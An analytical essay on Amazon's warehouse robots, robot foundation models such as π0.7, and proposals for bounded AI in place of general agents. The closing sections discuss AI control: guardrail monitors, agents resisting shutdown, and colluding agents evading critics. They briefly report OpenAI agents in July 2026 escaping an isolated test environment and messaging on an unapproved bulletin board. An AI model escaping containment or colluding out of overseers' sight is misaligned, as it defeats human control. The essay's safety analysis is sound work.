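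Another option is to change the container. *The Box Does Half the Picking*, a June 2026 essay, contrasts two approaches that Amazon uses side by side. Amazon made Vulcan smarter so that it could pick from fabric pods, whereas Sparrow picks from open boxes. When an arm lifts a product straight up out of a box, gravity keeps the neighbouring products in place. Vulcan has to pull products out sideways, which can drag others along, and about a quarter of its failed picks happened this way. Amazon still has a reason to keep the pods, because they store goods densely.

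### What a failure costs

When the stowing robot fails, it usually does so safely. In 9.3% of 100,000 attempts, it couldn't fit the product in, kept hold of it and sent it back to the queue, which took less than 20 seconds on average. Another 4.8% of attempts ended in a defect. In most of these, the product fell on the floor, and 0.24% of all attempts damaged something.

Defects cost more because a person has to put them right. One person can feed three stowing robots, which together stow 672 items an hour at the March rate. People would need about 2.8 hours of work to stow that many by hand. But the robots would also cause about 38 defects. If each took two minutes to fix, which is a guess, the robots would need almost 2.3 hours of human work in all, a saving of only 18%. Cutting defects to 1% of attempts would raise the saving to about 55%. (The calculation ignores human stowers' own mistakes,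 which would make the robots look better.)

Amazon's workers stow more than 14 billion items a year by hand. If robots took over 80% of that work with the same success and defect rates, they would need about 13 billion attempts and cause about 630 million defects a year. Hudson and colleagues therefore expect to focus on reducing defects as they add robots. Even a task that tolerates individual errors quite well can need its error rate to fall tenfold before automation saves much labour.

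### Blue Jay and Amazon's workforce

In October 2025 Amazon announced Blue Jay, a set of ceiling-mounted arms meant to pick, stow and consolidate products in one workspace. *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Amazon was testing it in South Carolina and said it could handle roughly 75% of items. Amazon stopped the project in January 2026. It later added a note to its original announcement, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), confirming that it no longer used Blue Jay but would keep using the underlying technology. *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months* (Sen, 2026) cites a Business Insider report that blamed high costs, complex manufacturing and implementation problems, which suggests that a robot can handle most products and still not be worth building in quantity.

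Vulcan has lasted longer. Amazon started with six of its stowing robots in Spokane, Washington, and then planned to add 30 more there. It also planned to roll out more in the United States and Germany in 2026 (Hogg, 2025), and Dresser now expects wider use in 2027. Amazon also expected to more than double its total number of robotic arms during 2026.

So far the robots have not reduced Amazon's headcount, which was above 1.5 million in 2024 and about 1.6 million in October 2026, according to Spider's Web's *W Amazonie pracuje już milion robotów i 1,6 mln ludzi. Na razie* (2026). Those totals include people who work outside warehouses, and a growing business could keep its headcount steady while using less labour per package. Briefly's *What will the robot jobs apocalypse look like?* summarises a New York Times report on internal plans to replace more than half a million jobs, partly by not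 hiring people the company would otherwise need. Spider's Web adds that robots may increase the pace of work for those who remain.

### What the owner can control

Picking had several advantages over driving. Amazon owned the building, a failed pick usually caused a delay of only seconds, and no official had to license the arm for each new task. Yet thirteen years after the Kiva purchase, the picking robot succeeded on only about 90% of attempted picks, even after software had removed many of the hard cases. This slow progress is probably due to how much products vary in shape, stiffness and position, since permits and the need for extreme reliability can't explain it.

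This counts against Brooks's premise that driving is among the easier things people do. A child can easily reach past one object to take another, but robots took about as long to do it usefully as cars took to drive themselves. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Waymo may have had far more money to spend on driving than Amazon spent on robot arms. But it fits Moravec's paradox, and it suggests that other manual work with varied objects may also be slow to automate, even where mistakes do little harm.

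Amazon's control over its warehouses helped most where it could remove the variation that robots would otherwise have to handle. It could level the floor, standardise the pods and keep people away, and drive units soon became routine. But it couldn't standardise the products without selling fewer kinds. Waymo has even less control, because it can use a geofence to limit which streets its cars drive on but can't control what people do there.

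When the work still varies, a machine that handles only some cases can still be useful if the hard ones are easy to identify beforehand and a person can take them over. This is easier in warehouses than in hospitals, because a camera can show whether a box is blocking a product, but a hospital often can't identify unusual scans in advance. Sorting, extra trips and repairs still offset some of the labour the machine saves.

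Amazon's most ambitious current plan avoids loose products. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) describes an internal project to automate the buildings where workers load packages into delivery vehicles, possibly with storage trays that put the packages in order. By that stage, each product is inside a labeled package, so the machines no longer have to deal with its shape. For the same reason, a hotel laundry that buys its own sheets in two sizes is a much better candidate for narrow automation than a laundrette, which has to wash whatever its customers bring in.

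## Robot foundation models: whether general training speeds up new tasks

Amazon spent years developing robot arms for particular jobs in its own buildings. Other companies hope to avoid starting again for each job. They train a robot foundation model, a single large model that learns from many tasks and robots, and then adapt it to a customer's work. If this succeeds, a new physical task could cost far less to automate than driving did.

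One of the most fully described of these models is π0.7, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that it can fold laundry, build boxes and operate an espresso machine with one set of learned parameters. They also give success rates for tasks and robots that the model had not practised on.

### From an instruction to a movement

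π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. About four-fifths of it started as Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from images and text. The robot therefore begins with some knowledge of what a toaster looks like and what "the largest plate" means. The rest is a smaller network, called the action expert, which produces the movements.

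The model receives up to four camera views, including one from each wrist, along with images from the past few seconds and the position of every joint. The Gemma part processes these together with the instruction. The action expert then starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into commands for the next 50 time steps, which is one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer plan, so it can respond within about half a second if a shirt slips.

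Starting from random numbers helps because a task often has several good solutions. If half the people in the training data reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, a network that learned only the average movement would knock the cup over. The action expert can go to either side, depending on the random numbers it starts from.

End-to-end driving models plan in much the same way, but a robot has to touch things that a car would avoid.

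### Learning from poor examples

Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot's arms remotely while a computer records the images and commands. Physical Intelligence collected these demonstrations on many kinds of robots, in laboratories and homes. It added public robot data, first-person videos of people doing chores, and images and text from the web. It also used recordings of robots controlled by its earlier models, including their failures.

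Recordings of failures can harm a model that learns by imitation, because it copies the mistakes too. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with a quality score from 1 to 5, the time taken and any stretches in which the robot was making a mistake. When the robot is working, its prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a time shorter than in 85% of the recordings of that task.

To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight models on different amounts of laundry data. Four models were trained with labels and four without. In each group, three models used the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings, and the fourth used all of them. The models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, but without labels, extra data could make the robot worse. Learning from worse recordings could lower the cost of training, since a robot produces failures by itself but good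 demonstrations take a skilled operator's time.

The prompt can also include pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate model generates new ones at least every four seconds. A picture of the gripper around the fridge handle shows how to hold it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify. The image model learned from pictures and videos on the web, so it gives the robot a second source of general knowledge.

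The generated pictures helped most when an instruction went against the pattern in the training data. That data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave, but Physical Intelligence had collected no examples of the reverse. When Ai and colleagues asked a robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the pictures were critical to success.

### One model against the specialists

Physical Intelligence had earlier trained separate models to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry, using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through practice and rewards. π0.7 performed about as well as these specialized models, and built more boxes and folded more items of mixed laundry per hour. It also performed nearly as well as models the company had fine-tuned for single tasks such as peeling vegetables, making a peanut butter sandwich and replacing a bin bag.

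This resembles translation, where general models caught up with dedicated ones. But π0.7's training data included attempts that the specialist models made during reinforcement learning. When Ai and colleagues removed the recordings of models performing tasks from the training data, performance fell on every task they compared.

The experiment is good evidence that one model can perform many tasks as well as specialist models can. It doesn't show that Physical Intelligence could have achieved this without training the specialists first. If the general model can't master a new task until a specialist has been trained for it, general training saves much less work than the comparison suggests.

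### Unfamiliar rooms and new chores

Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. The 14 scenarios each had three to six instructions, for tasks such as tidying, using furniture and cleaning up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than its two predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6.

That measure counts single instructions, so it is easier to score well on than a count of finished jobs. For example, a hypothetical robot that followed 90% of instructions, with independent errors, would complete about 59% of jobs that take five instructions.

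π0.7 could also do some short tasks that nobody had deliberately demonstrated, such as scooping rice into a cooker and pressing the plunger of a French press. Longer tasks were too hard to request in one sentence. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer involves several stages and can take five minutes, and the robot couldn't do it when simply told to.

The robot could, however, do the task when a person talked it through the steps, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used records of this coaching to train a component that gives the same kind of instructions automatically. In five tasks, the robot did about as well with this component as with a live coach. No operator had to demonstrate the movements, which makes this some of the best evidence that general training reduces the work needed to start a new task.

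It is hard to know how new these tasks were. The robot data contained no examples of them, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from other groups. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be recombining skills it learned elsewhere. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because the user still avoids collecting data for the new task.

Another experiment supports the idea that varied data matters. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the most varied 20% of the robot data and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data left, but the version without the most varied data did much worse on the short new tasks.

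### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Cross-embodiment transfer means using what a model learned on one robot body to do a task on another. Most of Physical Intelligence's folding data came from small, light, two-armed robots. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier and stand at the sides of the table. The company had no recordings of those arms folding anything.

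Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper and pressed the cloth against the table. On the larger UR5e, π0.7 instead picked the cloth up from directly above, which suits the robot's longer arms better.

For comparison, ten experienced operators controlled the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms.

| | Average task progress | Attempts that fully succeeded |
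|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |
| Ten human operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |

Task progress gives partial credit for an unfinished job. The model and the human operators finished about equally often, but the model's failed attempts got 28% of the way on average, while the operators' got 53%. These averages assume that every success counts as 100% progress.

The comparison is easy to overstate, because the operators were on their first attempts and would probably have improved. They were also steering an awkward machine, and most people could fold a shirt by hand almost every time. Still, 80% is striking for a robot with no folding data. It suggests companies could collect demonstrations on cheap, light robots and use them on industrial arms, where collecting data costs much more.

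Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80% for new tasks or new pairings of a task and a robot, and often above 90% for tasks in the training data.

### The work left for each new robot

Another model shows how much a few demonstrations on the target robot can matter. *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models that Horizon Robotics trained on more than 10,000 hours of data from 15 kinds of body. The software receives a standard description of each robot's joints, so the same command means the same movement on any robot.

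| Robot and tasks | Demonstrations of the tasks on that robot | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|
| Piper-X, five tasks learned on the related Piper | None | 63% |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, three tasks | A limited set | 70% |
| Franka Panda, single arm | Yes | 89% |
| Mobile robot with two arms | Yes | 93% |

The tasks differ between rows, so the demonstrations may not explain all of the difference in scores. The Piper-X result is still low for an easy case, since the model had already learned from both robots and lacked only those five tasks on one of them. The scores also measure progress through a task, so the share of attempts that fully succeeded can't have been higher than the scores.

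The humanoid result is more favorable to general training. The model had never learned from that robot, and the older π0.5 reached only 11% progress on the same tasks. A good general model can evidently make a small set of demonstrations much more useful, though people still have to collect them.

A success rate also doesn't measure the engineering work needed to achieve it. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that remains when engineers move a shared model to a new robot. They may have to connect the model's plans to the robot's skills, match its commands to the robot's controls, and get the robot to grip objects firmly without crushing them. They also have to make sure the robot can stop safely and recover after a failure.

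Three of the survey's researchers sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work that remained, and none ended up under safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues conclude that research on robot foundation models has not yet made safety and recovery a central goal, not that the problem is solved. The classification is only rough evidence for this, because each group got a single category and all three researchers agreed on that category for ten of the 21.

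Neglecting recovery would matter a great deal for robots that work without supervision. A robot holding a pan of hot oil, like a robotaxi, needs a safe way to abandon its task, and stopping in place may not be safe.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives a much more optimistic estimate of the effort involved, saying that engineers can adapt its July 2026 model to any two-armed robot in "just a few hours". That would be very little work to get started, but to compare the model with others, a buyer would also need to know how well the robot worked afterwards and which of the jobs on Domae's list those hours covered.

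### Laundry, parcels and car parts

Commercial deployments provide evidence from ordinary working conditions. In February, Physical Intelligence (2026) published reports from two customers, Weave and Ultra. Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses around San Francisco, and Ultra's pack online orders in American warehouses. Both companies wrote their own reports and benefit if the robots look good.

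One of Ultra's robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time. If Ultra does too, people were in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In principle, one person could then look after about 28 robots, but fewer in practice, because several would sometimes need help at once. The figure covers only one shift, though, and doesn't show whether the 17 minutes were a single long jam or a hundred ten-second corrections.

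Weave compared two versions of π0.6, both fine-tuned (trained further for a particular job). Physical Intelligence had also included Weave's recordings in the earlier, general training of one version. That version needed half as many human interventions per load of laundry and had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps. Mixing a customer's data into the general training can help considerably, but the improvement here came from data about laundry, the task being tested.

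In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting other companies fine-tune its latest models over the internet. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows an unusually wide range of uses, including a wheel loader that fills a dump truck in Utah with nobody in the cab. Almond, which makes a two-armed robot, spent four days improving a model until the robot could smooth the edges of parts used in its own assembly.

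Four days is far less than the years Amazon spent on its picking robots, but smoothing one kind of part is a much narrower job. The figure also measures how long it took to get the task working, not how reliable the robot became.

The process is much the same for every customer. A company collects demonstrations, trains the model, tests it on the robot and uses the failures to decide what to collect next. Waymo improves its driving software in a similar way. Physical Intelligence itself expects that construction, surgery and warehouse automation will each require "an entire company", even with a shared model to build on.

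Google DeepMind released its newest robot model on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

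A success rate can't exceed 100%, so even a 30% improvement requires a baseline of 77% or lower. The gains therefore came on tasks where the baseline failed at least 23% of the time. These gains show rapid progress, but mostly at levels of reliability that driving software passed long ago.

The most practical test took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot from Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

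凤凰网 points out that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. This makes the 96% success rate hard to interpret. If it came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 80% to nearly 100%. If it refers to single brackets, a container of ten would have all of them right only about two-thirds of the time. The success rate also doesn't show how many demonstrations the robot needed before the trial, which a factory owner would want to know before adding a second task.

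### From 90% to the reliability of a driverless car

Success on 60% to 80% of attempts amounts to only 0.4 to 0.7 nines of reliability, where each additional nine means a tenfold drop in the failure rate. The Mercedes trial reached 1.4 nines, and a robotaxi may need about six. These figures are in different units, but the gap is large under any reasonable conversion.

In the earlier cost example, a $50 billion general model broke even at 15 occupations if general training supplied the first two nines in each. If general training supplies only 0.4 to 0.7 of a nine, as it did on π0.7's new tasks, the model needs 43 to 75 occupations to break even. It would need fewer if general training also made the remaining nines cheaper to reach.

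Suppose a task needs six nines of reliability and each nine normally takes the same amount of work. If general training supplies only the first nine, it saves a sixth of the work. If it also halves the work for each later nine, it saves more than half. The two cases look the same in a demonstration of a new task, because they differ only in how much work it takes to improve the robot once it is fairly good.

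Ultra's experience gives some support to the second possibility. Its robots' success rates and speed improved with each new generation of Physical Intelligence's models, and the newest model also chose from a wider range of ways to recover in unusual situations. A better general model could help every customer with its long tail of rare situations at once, which no separately built system can do. But Ultra was also collecting more data as its robots worked, so the new models may not account for all of the improvement.

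Weave's comparison separates the causes better, but its result is less encouraging. Interventions fell by half, a gain of about 0.3 of a nine, and this required data from Weave's own robots. π0.7 also needed practice at particular tasks to match the specialists. In both cases, high performance came from combining broad training with a lot of experience of the job.

General training may help more with understanding than with movement. Google DeepMind tested whether its models would resist harmful requests to a robot disguised as normal ones. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's work, resisted 82% of them, and the newer general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%. That cuts failures by a factor of 36, or about one and a half nines. With only hundreds of prompts, however, 0.5% is just a few failures, and knowing that a request is dangerous is a different skill from holding a wet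 glass. (A robot that can only sort brackets has little need for this protection, so part of the gain offsets a risk that generality creates.)

A shortage of data may slow later progress. Domae and colleagues cite the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who argues that robots have nothing like the web's store of text because few recordings pair what a robot saw with the commands it received. Goldberg expects useful data to accumulate only once conventional engineering has made robots reliable enough to put to work. Laundries and warehouses are good places to begin because a person can easily fix a robot's mistakes there, by refolding a shirt or repacking a box. Robots could then gather experience while they are still far too unreliable for riskier tasks such as lifting a patient.

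Physical Intelligence's and Google DeepMind's results don't show that general training helps robots get from 90% success to near a robotaxi's reliability any faster. A direct test would fine-tune an older and a newer general model on the same customer's data, then count failures over many thousands of jobs. To show with 95% confidence that a packing robot fails less than once in a thousand orders, a company needs about 3,000 orders in a row without a failure, which would take 30 hours at 100 orders an hour. If the newer model reached that level with a tenth of the demonstrations the older one needed, general training would clearly be speeding up the move to high reliability as well as early progress.

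## Proposals to use bounded systems in place of general agents

A general model can run a robot that only sorts brackets, so developers can use broad training without building a general agent. Some researchers fear that a highly capable agent with its own goals might resist people's attempts to correct it or switch it off, so they want developers to limit systems in this way deliberately. Their proposals differ in what they limit, and driverless cars are better evidence for some proposals than for others.

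### Services, tools and a scientist without goals

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that advanced AI could take the form of a large collection of services, such as translating a book or designing a spacecraft, rather than a single agent. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One service would be to develop new services, so the collection could eventually do everything people want from a general agent. A service may also know far more than its task seems to require. For example, deep knowledge of chemistry would help a translation service translate chemistry textbooks, without extending its task beyond translation.

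Drexler notes that self-driving software drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and he expects future systems for cancer research to work in particular laboratories. He also uses the cars to show why developers should pool what machines learn. If *N* cars share their experience and engineers promptly correct each new error, the chance that a given car will meet a particular error is at most 1/*N*, or one in 4,000 for a fleet of Waymo's size. That limit holds only if the corrections work, and Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after the company had updated their software.

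Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a related case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He worries about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* quotes him as saying that only humans combine all three at present. His campaign says that systems with high levels of all three "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure". He thinks AI without that combination, which he calls Tool AI, could provide almost everything people want and is probably manageable in principle.

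Aguirre's argument doesn't depend on driving, but a robotaxi fits his scheme easily. It is autonomous and drives well, and it has almost no generality. Office agents are harder to place. Aguirre told TWiT that today's AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", which is no longer a good description of agents that work unaided for hours.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues propose a general AI system without goals, which they call "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. It argues that people could lose control of a system only if it had all three. Scientist AI would have broad knowledge, but it could only answer questions with probabilities. One part would generate theories to explain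 the data. Another would answer questions by averaging over all the plausible theories, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well.

The averaging matters when the Scientist AI is used as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they happen. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but an action has a 10% chance of causing harm under the first and a 0.1% chance under the second. A model that used only the second theory would report 0.1%. The Scientist AI would average the two and report about 5%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. Waymo's software also checks each planned path before the car follows it, but that check is much easier because traffic law and physics define most of what it has to block.

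Bengio and colleagues mention driving only briefly, as an example of a narrow agent. Developers can train such an agent for a single task and limit its actions to driving the car. Bengio and colleagues write that narrow agents "might be operated safely" if the remaining risk of losing control is small enough. Driving supports this suggestion but is hardly evidence for the Scientist AI. A robotaxi is a narrow agent that has a destination and acts on the world continuously, whereas the Scientist AI would be general and would not act at all.

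### The argument from driving

People who cite driverless cars in favour of bounded AI are relying on something like this:

1. Driving is an open-ended task.
2. Companies automated it without a general agent.
3. The result is safer than human drivers.
4. Other work resembles driving in the ways that matter.

If all four are true, bounded systems could do much other open-ended work safely, and society would have less reason to build general agents.

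Driving counts as open-ended only if unexpected situations still arise within the limits the company has set. An airport shuttle on an enclosed track doesn't qualify, because engineers have removed nearly everything unexpected. Driving on city streets does, because even with freeways excluded, a Waymo has to deal with burning vehicles, hand signals from police officers and oddly placed cones.

The claim that no general agent was involved is true of the car, even though Waymo uses a general model to help interpret rare scenes. It is less true of the service, because when the software is stuck, it can send a request to a person, who has the general intelligence the car lacks. The record therefore shows that a bounded system can do nearly all of an open-ended job with help from a few people. The claim may also become less relevant if general agents write the next version of the driving software,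 because the company would then be using general agents even though the car would still be narrow.

Waymo's safety record is strong, but Cruise's cars were just as narrow and crashed more often than human ride-hailing drivers. Narrowness alone evidently doesn't make a system safe. Waymo's record also doesn't establish that a narrow system drives more safely than a general agent, because nobody has run a comparable fleet driven by general agents.

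The three proposals are also mainly about a different kind of safety from the one Waymo measures, since they focus on keeping AI systems under human control and a crash rate measures accidents. People can expect a Waymo not to resist a shutdown because they know from its design that it lacks the knowledge and means to do so. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider narrow systems in general unlikely to have the broad knowledge needed to escape human control.

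The argument depends mostly on other work resembling driving. To suit a bounded system, a job has to come in units that somebody can accept or refuse beforehand, tolerate interruption, and employ enough people to repay the cost of a separate system. Much of radiology falls short because hospitals often can't pick out the suitable scans in advance. Without this resemblance to other work, driving shows only that at least one open-ended job doesn't need a general AI agent. This refutes the claim that all such jobs need one, but it leaves open how many others are like driving.

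### What makes a driverless car containable

People can limit what a driverless car does and stop it when they need to. The table lists the features that make this possible, along with any equivalents in two invented examples. One is a hospital scheduler that assigns patients, surgeons and operating theatres. The other is a research assistant that reads papers, proposes hypotheses and runs some of the experiments.

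| Feature | Driverless car | Hospital scheduler | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | Approved streets and conditions | One hospital's theatres, beds and staff | Named instruments, databases and budgets, though the subject is hard to bound |
| Fixed goal | The passenger's address | A disputed balance of urgency, waiting times and staff hours | A question that may change with each result |
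| Safe stop | Pulling over | Keeping the last approved timetable while a person takes over | Leaving a draft unfinished, or a separate procedure for each experiment |
| Help line | Remote staff | Surgeons and ward managers | A researcher, if the assistant recognises that it needs one |
| No means of acting beyond the job | Output limited to controlling the car | Permission to change the timetable and nothing else | Hard to ensure if it can run code or use the internet |

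The scheduler has close equivalents for most of these, but it is harder to stop safely than a car, because a parked car usually stays safe while a frozen timetable gets more out of date every hour. If emergencies and cancellations change a tenth of the planned operations each day, 10% of the timetable is out of date after one day and 27% after three. Stopping the scheduler safely therefore requires a prompt handover to someone who can still do the job by hand, so a hospital that dismissed all its human schedulers would no longer have a minimal risk condition.

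Setting the scheduler's goal also takes more care than giving a self-driving car an address. If managers told it to treat as many patients as possible, it would fill an eight-hour day with eight one-hour operations rather than two four-hour cancer operations. Restricting its access wouldn't prevent this, because the harm would come from the timetable itself. Drexler suggests that criteria for what people approve of may be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A hospital timetable falls somewhere between the two, but doctors can read it and object before anyone follows it.

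Drexler discusses an example close to the research assistant, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. In it, people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and it steals resources or kidnaps test subjects. Drexler replies that developers would have little reason to treat cancer research as one task. Separate systems could model cells, run experiments and write up results, while people supervised spending and clinical trials, as laws and institutional rules already typically require.

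Dividing the work this way makes it easier to say what stopping means. The parts that only read and write can stop at any moment, since an unfinished draft harms nobody. An experiment may need hours of further work before it is safe to leave. Somebody may have to cool a reaction vessel, or monitor a patient who has taken half a course of a drug, so each experiment needs a stopping procedure before it begins. Switching off the assistant also can't recall information it has already published, such as instructions for making a dangerous virus.

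The assistant differs from a car mainly in how much it can affect. Driving software produces a path for one vehicle, but an assistant that runs code can do whatever the code can do. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely, so confining an AI to the internet doesn't restrict it much. Even without internet access, it could influence the people who read its answers. A laboratory could give the assistant a stored copy of the literature and let it add experiments to a queue for a person to approve. This would be less convenient and would still depend on the computer's security, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

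### Would agents outcompete tools?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools even if the tools were safer. His economic argument is that a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a firm that lets its software act will be faster and cheaper. If software takes one minute per step and a person takes ten minutes to approve each step, a 100-step task takes 100 minutes without approval and 1,100 with it. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run can learn more than one that takes what it is given.

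Driving supports the economic part of Branwen's argument. Driver-assistance software is a tool in this sense, and companies have spent billions to go beyond it because the large saving comes from removing the driver. But a robotaxi still does only one job, so competition favoured autonomy without requiring generality. The argument is therefore a serious problem for systems that only advise, such as the Scientist AI, and a much smaller one for narrow agents.

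Drexler accepts that the need for speed will favour direct AI control in tasks such as guiding missiles and trading shares. He thinks people can keep the larger decisions, since a system that could make an excellent decision could also offer them excellent options. In the hundred-step example, a single approval at the end would add only ten minutes. This works if nothing irreversible happens before then and the person understands what they are approving.

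On learning, Drexler separates a system's development from its use. Waymo can search its whole fleet's records for lessons without letting each car experiment on the road. Bengio and colleagues argue that good probabilities are enough to design informative experiments, so science doesn't need an agent that pursues results. But they admit that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. They also agree with Branwen that competition favours agents, and they see global coordination as the only solution.

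Drexler argued in 2019 that general agents would offer "no compelling value" over a collection of services, yet companies now sell them for many kinds of office work. These agents usually work on a task that a person has given them and then stop, so they are still some way from the self-modifying agents with open-ended goals that Drexler had in mind. But customers clearly value having one product that does many jobs.

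### Tasks nobody has specified

Somebody has to decide in advance what a bounded system is for, but a lot of work begins with a request nobody foresaw. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile covering a region. Software would convert a request into a list of numbers that gives its position, then find the nearest suitable service. If no service covered the request, a development service would build one, which would take longer and cost more.

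*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, objects that he neglected foundation models. The report gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Drexler's own update, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, extends the services idea to large language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. The two views are compatible because many services can share one general model, which makes each service cheaper to build.

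Sharing a general model also weakens the limits. A network trained only to drive can't write an email, whatever people permit it to do. A general model assigned to bookkeeping may be able to write malicious code, and then only its training, instructions and access settings prevent it from doing so.

A newly built service has no safety record. If a development service produces 1,000 new services in a year, and their owner wants 95% confidence that each one fails seriously less than once in 1,000 tasks, each would need about 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, or three million in all. Some of the services might be for jobs that come up only twice, and people would have to check those results themselves. A general agent has the same problem with an unfamiliar request, so this is no reason to prefer one. But newly built services would lack much of the advantage that Waymo gets from repeating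 one task over hundreds of millions of miles.

### Harm within the limits

A narrow system can kill people while doing the kind of task its makers built it for. A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over after a collision, so the manoeuvre meant to make the car safe caused the further injury.

A narrow goal doesn't make a system safe if it can pursue that goal by any means. Drexler imagines a system with unrestricted access to the internet and the sole objective of increasing the money in certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then spread false news or crash a power grid. He also warns that services could help criminals, and that companies could use them to make products more addictive. Removing an AI's goals wouldn't prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could ask the Scientist AI to help design a biological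 weapon. They propose having a second copy screen its answers, and say laws and treaties would also be necessary.

Several narrow agents might also do together what none could do alone. Bengio and colleagues worry that agents with complementary skills could collude. Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent this by using many different systems, setting some of them to criticise the others and giving them no memory of earlier problems. If five critics each catch a deceptive plan 60% of the time, all five will miss it about 1% of the time if they are independent, but 40% of the time if they are copies of one model that miss the same plans.

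The OpenAI agents that exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board in July 2026 had similar objectives and a way to observe one another's actions, two of the features that Drexler expected to make collusion easier. That supports his account of when collusion happens. It also shows that a leading company may not take the precautions he considered natural.

### How much time institutions have

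The choice between bounded systems and general agents is less urgent if AI changes society slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI affects society. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

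If they are right, regulators and employers may have time to work out stated domains, approval steps and stopping procedures one occupation at a time. Bengio and colleagues would not want to rely on that, because a single system that escaped control could do enormous damage before most organisations had adapted to AI. The two sides disagree partly about whether AI must be in wide use before it can cause the worst harms.

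Self-driving cars only partly support Kapoor and colleagues' argument. Robotaxi companies needed time to buy cars, obtain permits and train local firefighters, but they waited longest for software reliable enough to drive alone, which is a matter of capability. Office agents can also spread without vehicles and, in most cases, without permits.

Kapoor and colleagues call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the hospital example, resilience could mean running the operating theatres without the scheduler one day a month. Staff would stay in practice, and managers could switch the software off as soon as they had doubts.
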